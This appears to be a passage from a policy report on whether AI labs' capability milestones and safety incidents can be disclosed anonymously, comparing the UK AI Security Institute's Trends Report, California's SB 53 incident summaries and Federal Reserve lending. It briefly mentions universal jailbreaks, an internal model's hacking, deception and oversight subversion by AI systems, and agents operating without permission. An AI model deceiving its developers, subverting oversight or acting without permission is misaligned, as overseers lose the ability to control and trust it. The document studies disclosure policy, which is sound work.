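The match for apprentice tasks is the weakest. In the joint test, an older model had already scored 29 percent at that level, so the Trends Report must have used different tasks or a different way of averaging. The expert-level match is also uncertain, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the same quarter. But a reader can still narrow more than 30 models to one or two in each row.

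For the institute's experiments on political persuasion, readers don't need to guess. The Trends Report calls some of the models in them "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C", but the researchers had published the full study with names five months earlier. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, list the estimated training compute of each model. The Trends Report plots persuasiveness against the same measure, so the horizontal position of a dot gives away its name:

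| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o share a horizontal position on the chart but differ in height, so the effective number of candidates for each of these dots is one. The Trends Report refers readers to the study, so the institute can't have been using the letters to keep anything secret.

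Names would have mattered more in the chapter on safeguards. The institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of requests its developer has trained it to refuse. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The company whose model took 10 minutes would presumably not want to be named.

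Even there, the charts contain clues. One chart plots models from six unnamed providers by how often attacks on them succeed and by their score on GPQA, a public science test. Companies often announce their GPQA scores, so a reader could try to match those to the dots, although scores can differ by a few points depending on who runs the test. The institute also credits recent progress partly to safety methods from OpenAI and Anthropic, so many readers will suspect that one of them made the stronger model.

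Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt to name the models in the Trends Report, probably because there was little to gain. The report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. The AI Security Institute had access to some of them before release, but by December the public knew the models existed and roughly what they could do, so withholding the names mostly hid how they ranked. A milestone notice would hide which company has a model that outsiders have never seen, so reporters would have a much stronger reason to identify the company.

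The institute promised regular editions, but prominent follow-ups in 2026 were posts comparing models by name. One of them, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, updates a trend from the Trends Report. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The new chart names older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

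The institute also published direct comparisons. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. Defenders can use a list like this to decide which models to prepare for, but from a series of anonymous records they can learn only that the danger is growing.

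The change also weakened the anonymity of the earlier charts, because readers can use the named results, which go back to 2022, to identify dots that had no names. A body that publishes anonymous notices should therefore decide at the outset whether it will ever publish named results from the same tests, since doing so would end the lab's anonymity.

### California's summary of safety incidents

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual report, starting January 1, 2027. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and anything that another law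 prohibits it from releasing.

The law doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", and it sets no minimum number of developers. This part of the law also doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report, although the state's online register of such reports has a column for links to them. In August 2026 that register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the first report as due on January 1 and showed none filed. Cal OES's web page for developers, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to report an incident confidentially but not how the office will anonymize it.

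Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report to the office gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Any one of these details could identify the lab if the office published it.

The incidents themselves will often be hard to hide. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's definition, which covers the same four kinds of incident as the FRONTIER Act's. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

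The press will usually cover an event that injures or kills people before the annual report comes out. Deception inside a lab is the kind of event most likely to stay secret, so anonymity matters most in those cases.

The possible labs are about the same as for a milestone notice. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* lists four of the five likely US labs as examples of developers the law covers, and the fifth, xAI, is an obvious addition. Smaller developers that train a frontier model also have to report incidents, but few can afford to train one.

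How hard the office's task is depends on how many incidents it receives. Suppose there are five developers, A to E, and the office publishes the exact number of incidents.

If a report's count is zero, readers learn that the office reviewed no incidents reported by labs. If the press has covered an alarming event at one lab, such as the hacking by OpenAI's internal model, readers also learn that either the office hasn't reviewed it or the lab didn't report it, perhaps because the law didn't require a report.

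Suppose the report shows only one incident. If the incident is already in the press, readers will match it to the lab immediately. They will also learn that the lab reported it and that the other four had nothing on the office's list. If the incident is still secret, an outsider has five candidates, while a lab that reported nothing can rule itself out and has four.

Suppose the office reports two incidents, and the press has already covered one of them, at lab A. The other could also be A's. If the office adds the harmless-sounding detail that the incidents came from two developers, readers can rule out A, which leaves four candidates. Any of those four labs that reported nothing can also rule itself out, which leaves it with three.

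Suppose three developers reported ten incidents, with seven from A, two from B and one from C. The total meets the three-respondent minimum, but B can subtract its own two and conclude that A reported at most eight. The total also fails a 15 percent version of the p-percent rule, because C's single incident is only 14 percent of A's seven. A table that divided the incidents by the four kinds and by whether they involved internal use would be worse. At most one of its eight cells could include all three developers, because C has only one incident.

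The office could therefore publish "fewer than three" for zero, one or two incidents, and a range such as "six to fifteen, from at least three developers" for ten. It should set these categories before it knows the first year's count. A yearly schedule already hides the timing fairly well, since the report would come out an average of about six months after an incident.

The public learns very little from "fewer than three." Lawmakers, who may see the incident reports themselves, learn more, though CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrecy claims may lead to redactions. The office could add general advice about preventing a type of accident, unless that advice would fit only one well-known incident.

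California also has to coordinate two reports. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports from lab employees by the same January deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An employee and a company may report the same event. If one office wrote "fewer than three" and the other described a complaint about a model deceiving its developer, readers could connect the two reports.

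Whistleblowers also need protection from their employers, who have inside knowledge that could identify them. A lab that recognizes its own incident in the summary may know that only six people worked on it. The attorney general should therefore leave out the subject of a complaint unless employees at several companies have raised it.

Another provision could shrink the candidate set. The office may accept federal incident reporting as a substitute if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route declares it to the office. Those federal rules need not require developers to report to California. If a declaration became public, readers might be able to rule that lab out for every incident in the state's report.

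### Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve lends to sound banks through its discount window in exchange for collateral. Banks often avoid borrowing there because they fear that depositors and other lenders who learn of a loan will take it as a sign of weakness. Economists call this reluctance stigma.

The Fed doesn't name borrowers when they borrow, but until March 2020 it published weekly lending totals for each of its 12 districts. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) describes these totals as one way to identify a borrower, especially outside New York. For example, a very large loan in a small district could only have gone to one of the district's few large banks.

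Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found that on an average day between April 2014 and early March 2020, only 1.1 banks in the whole country had a loan from the Federal Reserve's discount window, so most district totals above zero must have belonged to a single bank. Readers still had to work out which bank in the district it was, and many banks could have taken a small loan.

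Names also came out through the press. In August 2007 the *Financial Times* reported that Deutsche Bank had used the window on the previous business day. That month *The Guardian* reported that Barclays had borrowed from the Bank of England, which runs a similar facility. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered most from this kind of leak. The BBC revealed that the bank had received emergency funds, and an official British report later concluded that the leak had played a key part in its collapse. Bankers and investors can also guess that a bank has borrowed by watching how it behaves in the markets, for instance if it suddenly stops seeking money elsewhere.

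#### What banks paid to avoid the window

Economists can measure how much banks feared being identified as discount window borrowers, because the Fed offered the same banks another way to borrow. In December 2007 it began auctioning loans, usually for 28 days. Banks could instead borrow from the window against the same collateral, at a rate they knew in advance, and get the money on the same day as the auction's winners.

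Every winner of an auction paid the lowest successful bid. A bank that bid below the window's rate would therefore either win and pay less than that rate, or lose and borrow from the window. Bidding above the window's rate could only make the loan more expensive, so a bank had no reason to do it unless it wanted to avoid the window.

More than half of the participants did bid above it. Armantier and colleagues estimate that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points extra, and 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is roughly $340,000 and $980,000.

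The Fed had designed the auctions to make individual borrowers less conspicuous. Banks applied together on a fixed date and received the money three days later, so taking part didn't make a bank look desperate. No bank could take more than a tenth of the money on offer, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. Banks borrowed far more through the auctions than from the discount window.

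#### Whether better anonymity helped

The Fed has since begun releasing the names of discount window borrowers after two years, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires. But in March 2020 it stopped showing each district's loans separately and merged them with other assets. Truth in Accounting quotes the Fed as saying that this change supported the goal of encouraging banks to use the window.

The eight largest U.S. banks tried to help at about the same time by announcing that they had all borrowed. Their share of the window's lending was 21 percent in the last three weeks of March 2020, but it fell to 5 percent over the next two years and to zero from July 2022. They may not have needed the money, but smaller banks that did need it could no longer point to them as fellow borrowers.

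The stigma survived. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar compared the window's rate with the rates banks paid each other for overnight loans. They found that stigma had reappeared eight months before the bank failures of March 2023 and had not faded much a year after them. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, small U.S. banks took more than half of their overnight loans in this market at rates averaging 0.13 percentage points above the window's.

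Low-quality collateral doesn't explain this well, because many of these banks had already placed enough acceptable assets with the Fed to borrow there. The suspicion of borrowers was also inaccurate, since banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank, while those that paid extra to avoid it were more than three times as likely to fail. Some economists think releasing names after two years has added to the stigma, though banks also fear being called bailout recipients.

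### What carries over to four or five labs

The Fed's most successful method of hiding borrowers' names needed at least ten borrowers, so a publishing body can't copy it with only five labs, each as conspicuous as the one large bank in a small district. Fixed bulletin dates and a common test day would provide some of the same protection. The eight banks' joint announcement suggests that a voluntary version might not last, since each company can quietly stop taking part once the publicity is over.

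Banks' willingness to pay also suggests that labs would go to some trouble to avoid triggering a notice. A lab could postpone a decisive test or argue that its model falls slightly short of the definition. Economists could detect the banks' behavior by comparing two interest rates, but a lab that delays a test leaves no such evidence. The publishing body could check for avoidance afterwards by testing each major model when it goes on sale. If a model easily met the definition and its lab had never reported it, the lab would need to explain why.

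The Fed's experience suggests that releasing names after two years may discourage labs from reporting voluntarily, since they would expect to be named eventually. A legal duty to report would make this less of a problem, so delayed naming suits a law better than a voluntary agreement with CAISI.

| | UK Trends Report | California's SB 53 report | Federal Reserve lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | more than 30 models, nearly all of them public | about five large developers | thousands of banks |
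| Side information | release dates, named studies and public test scores | press coverage and labs' own statements | loan sizes, market behavior and, until 2020, district totals |
| What officials blur | names of models and companies | names and details of single incidents | names, for two years |
| Whether names came out | some, mainly through the institute's own publications | no report as of August 2026 | some within days through the press, the rest after two years by law |
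| Difference from a milestone notice | little was secret | serious incidents will often be in the news already | far more candidates to hide among |

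## Choosing between an anonymous notice and other disclosures

A publishing body that can't count on anonymity can disclose a milestone in other ways. It could name the lab but leave out the technical details, or tell only the government. It could have every lab report on the same date, or publish a total for the whole industry. It could also release the lab's name after a fixed delay.

| Disclosure | Typical wait | What the public learns | Who has to answer for it | Main risk to the lab |
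|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous quarterly bulletin | 46 days on average, plus checking | some lab has reached the milestone | nobody in public | readers identify it, or blame it for another lab's milestone |
| Named notice without details | one month for the lab's own report, nearly four with an outside review, in Anthropic's case | which lab, and roughly how far it has got | the lab | theft and political pressure |
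| Confidential report | 7 days under the AI Incident Reporting Act | nothing | the lab, but only to officials | leaks |
| Every lab on the same date | 46 days on average, if quarterly | where each lab stands | every lab | rivals learn who is ahead and who is behind |
| Industry-wide total | a quarter or more | the general trend | nobody | rivals subtract their own figures |
| Anonymous, then named | as for the bulletin, plus a fixed period for the name | the milestone now, the lab later | the lab, but late | early identification, then certain identification |

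### What Anthropic disclosed under its own name

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example of a disclosure that names the lab but leaves out the details. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year.

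Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the key evidence because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen data on training methods, computing power, unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model, and a competitor could use almost any of it to plan its own training runs. The redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see where METR looked before reporting that it found none.

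METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review of a different section of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a publishing body shouldn't depend on such restraint. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving labs only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with evaluators keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

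Outside reviewers can add to what a lab discloses. METR, for example, reviewed the August report's section on automated research and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public version of the report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the lab had been anonymous, the public would have had to rely on the publishing body to notice the difference.

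Anthropic's risk report covered the period up to July 15. Anthropic published it 30 days later, on August 14, and METR's review came out 113 days after the cutoff. A quarterly bulletin would usually be faster than that review, but a named lab can publish its own account first and let reviewers correct it later, as Anthropic did.

The redactions have already caused a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary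 committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne doesn't have the evidence, but he knows which company to ask for it. After an anonymous notice, he would have had to write to five companies, four of which might have had no relevant evidence.

### Whether the details need more protection than the name

In its dealings with METR, Anthropic was much more protective of its methods than of its identity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company won't publicly share certain things, including compute and training information and anything useful to malicious actors. Instead, Anthropic shows this material to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions.

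Anthropic made a similar choice in April, when it announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do before any general release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company published detailed benchmark results and reported a significant leap in cyber abilities. But it wouldn't explain how it achieved the gains, saying only that human research was responsible and that it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as calling this its most direct evidence but also the piece it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive.

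When competitors can guess which lab reached a milestone, as they often can, they gain little from being told its name. In the four-lab example, after reading an anonymous notice, lab B was already 84 percent sure that lab A had reached the milestone. Learning about A's training data and methods would help B more, and might save B months of experiments.

However, both examples come from one company that volunteered. When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public and had already told investors that it might soon cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Naming it therefore revealed little, and some investors probably liked the news. A lab that had reached a dangerous capability before securing its model weights would have more reason to worry about being named, because thieves would learn where to find the weights and could copy them without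 knowing how the lab trained the model.

Most published proposals keep sensitive details confidential. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want labs to give the public high-level summaries of what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details. For example, a lab would promptly tell regulators whether an internal model belonged to the same family as a public one, and tell the public after a short delay. Labs would report benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove every risk to a lab's reputation, since regulators may still dislike what they find.

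Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise favor publishing facts about particular companies and would withhold only some specifics of new breakthroughs. The disagreement with supporters of anonymous notices is mainly about whether the public needs to know which company is involved. The public may not need to know this for a general debate about automated research, but it does to judge whether a particular company's safeguards are good enough.

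### Reports that only the government reads

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors confidential quarterly filings, which would keep both the lab's name and the details from the public. California already has a similar requirement under SB 53, which makes large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out, the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves. A lab could therefore probably comply without mentioning that it had reached a milestone. To be useful, a filing rule would have to require labs to state whether any of their models meets the government's definition of a milestone.

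A confidential filing lets officials question the lab and check its answers. A quarterly filing could still reach them three months late, so they also need a rule like the seven-day deadline in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Neither the filing nor the deadline informs voters. If officials received a report about automated research and did nothing, the public would not know there had been anything to act on, which is close to the situation Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to prevent.

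### Reports by every lab on the same date

If every lab had to state on the same day whether it had a model that met a shared definition of the milestone, no lab could reveal itself by staying silent. Labs that hadn't reached the milestone could also say so without exposing a competitor that had relied on a promise of anonymity.

The nearest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating without permission, and covered the same four weeks at each company. Apart from the redactions METR noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The companies could therefore report jointly under their own names, at least on a subject that reveals less about training methods than automated research does.

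The pilot also didn't include xAI, and a voluntary scheme can do little about a missing lab. If four labs answer "no" and the fifth doesn't answer, readers will suspect the fifth. To avoid this, a law would have to cover every lab that could plausibly have reached the milestone.

Labs that are behind would dislike this form of disclosure most, because it would show customers and investors that they hadn't reached the milestone. A public list of who has automated research could also make other labs feel they have to speed up their own automation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that this may happen if one company visibly shifts computing power to internal use. An anonymous notice could have the same effect, though, because the other labs would learn that a competitor was ahead.

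### Totals that labs can compute without showing their figures

Some information is useful without naming the labs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect four measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. A total reveals less about each company than separate figures do, so labs might contribute data that they would not publish themselves.

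Figures that combine all the labs can hide a milestone that only one has reached. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and the pace at the other four labs hadn't changed. The average would be 1.2 times the old pace, and few readers would see reason for concern.

Labs might also object to giving the government their figures at all. They could instead use secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several parties' data without anyone seeing another party's input. Boston employers have used it to compare men's and women's pay across the city.

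The simplest version works for sums. Take labs K, L and M from the earlier example, which have 100, 60 and 10 units of research compute:

1. Each lab splits its figure into three numbers. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its figure.
2. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other labs.
3. Each lab adds the three numbers it now holds and announces the last three digits.
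4. Anyone can add the announced numbers. The last three digits of the result are the total.

| | Held by K | Held by L | Held by M | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K's figure | 412 | 305 | 383 | 100 |
| L's figure | 771 | 94 | 195 | 60 |
| M's figure | 238 | 650 | 122 | 10 |
| Announced | 421 | 49 | 700 | 170 |

K sees only one of L's three numbers, 771, which would be just as likely if L's figure were 5 or 900. The labs get the correct total, and no official ever holds the separate figures.

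But the total is still 170, so L can still work out K's compute to within 10 percent, just as it could if a government office had done the addition. The cryptography protects the inputs during the calculation but can't prevent a lab from inferring them from the result, so the statistical agencies' rules still apply. The labs could build the p-percent rule into the calculation and release the total only if it passed, although a refusal would suggest that one or two labs dominated the total.

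The method could also produce a milestone bulletin without telling any official which lab was involved. Each lab would enter 0 if it hadn't reached the milestone and a random number if it had, so a total other than 0 would mean that at least one lab had. However, if only one lab had reached the milestone, it would recognize its own number as the total and learn that no other lab had. More elaborate versions can avoid this by releasing only a "yes" or "no". Every lab that entered 0 would still know that a "yes" was about another lab, so rivals would learn as much as from an ordinary anonymous notice.

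If officials don't know which lab reached a milestone, they can't leak its name, and they have no report for a journalist to request. But they also can't test the model, help guard its weights or notice that a lab has entered a false answer. Secure computation therefore suits routine totals, with auditors checking each lab's figures separately, better than it suits milestones that might call for a quick response.

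### Releasing the name later

An anonymous notice could include a date on which the publishing body will name the lab. The Federal Reserve's two-year delay would be too long for most purposes. At Anthropic's recent rate of one flagship model every 26 days, a lab would release about 28 in that time, so lawmakers would be asking about safeguards on a model no longer in use.

Six months would be a better compromise. The lab would release about seven flagship models in that time, so the staff involved would probably still be there and the decisions would still be relevant. Open-weight models would usually have caught up or come close by then, so stolen weights would be worth much less. Disclosure should be automatic, because the lab and the officials who had supervised the lab might otherwise prefer to delay it.

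### Whether anonymity makes labs more candid

Supporters of anonymity argue that a lab with less to fear from publicity will report earlier and say more. Anthropic's August report lends this some support, because the company was more candid in the private version about how fast research had become. But both versions carried the company's name and differed in who would read them, so a confidential report to the government might bring the same candor without a promise to keep the lab's name from the public.

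Labs sometimes admit embarrassing mistakes publicly too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of about eleven months that the company disclosed in the same August report. One company's admissions don't show how its competitors would behave, and outsiders can't tell what the company left out. A lab that has weaker safeguards and doesn't regularly publish risk reports might well disclose nothing unless it could do so anonymously.

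Anonymity also makes a lab's claims harder to check. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report despite its weak evidence, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months and nobody had reported it automating research in a key field. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a figure that Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview, and considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its staff work four times as fast. Readers of an anonymous notice can't compare its claims with other evidence in this way, because they don't know which company or model it describes.

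Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. That objection applies partly to METR's redacted assessment and much more to an anonymous notice, which gives readers neither the evidence nor the name of the company they could ask for it.

Anonymity can also harm the other labs. If one of five candidate labs has reached the milestone, up to four others are under suspicion for something they didn't do. Anonymity also denies a lab credit for excellent safeguards and lets a careless lab hide among its competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues expect openness to improve safety partly because companies want to look "best in class", but that incentive works only if people can tell the companies apart.

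With an anonymous notice, the publishing body would know which lab was involved and could hold it to account in private, but the public would have to trust that it had. Anonymity might be worth accepting in a voluntary scheme, where the alternative is often no report at all. It is harder to justify once a law requires labs to report and penalizes those that don't, because the government no longer needs to offer anonymity to get the information.

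### Steps for choosing a disclosure

The publishing body should choose the form of disclosure before any lab reports, because a choice made afterwards can reveal which lab it was. For example, if the body named labs only with their consent, readers of an anonymous notice would suspect whichever candidate lab disliked publicity most. The first five steps therefore come before a report, and the last three after it.

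1. Decide what readers need the information for. If they need to follow a trend, publish an industry-wide total that passes the p-percent rule. The remaining steps are for milestones.
2. Require a confidential report, with the lab's name, within seven days of the decisive test. Officials need this whatever the public hears.
3. If a law covers every serious candidate, have all of them report publicly on the same date against the same definition. Let them redact methods, training data and compute, but not the result. Outside reviewers should state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.
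4. If no such law exists, test the template for an anonymous bulletin shortly before each reporting date, using the Bayes calculation and a panel of outsiders. Use current news, and include earlier notices.
5. Tell the labs the outcome before they report. If no candidate exceeds 50 percent, the bulletin will be anonymous. If one does, the bulletin will name any lab that has reached the milestone, which also clears the leading suspect if readers have guessed wrong.
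6. When a report arrives, decide whether the public has to act at once, for instance because of stolen weights or software that needs urgent patches. If so, publish a named notice within days and leave out the technical details.
7. Otherwise, publish on the next scheduled date in the form already announced.
8. If that notice was anonymous, release the name six months later.

For a bulletin on automated research at the end of December 2026, the body would reach step 5 before any lab reported. No law requires all the labs to report together. The probability that the lab was Anthropic would start close to 50 percent, and Anthropic's share-offering filing and METR's assessment would make it an even more obvious guess. The body would have to tell the labs that this bulletin would identify them by name, and under a voluntary agreement some of them might then decline to report. A milestone in a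 field where three labs had recently published similar results would be more likely to pass the test.
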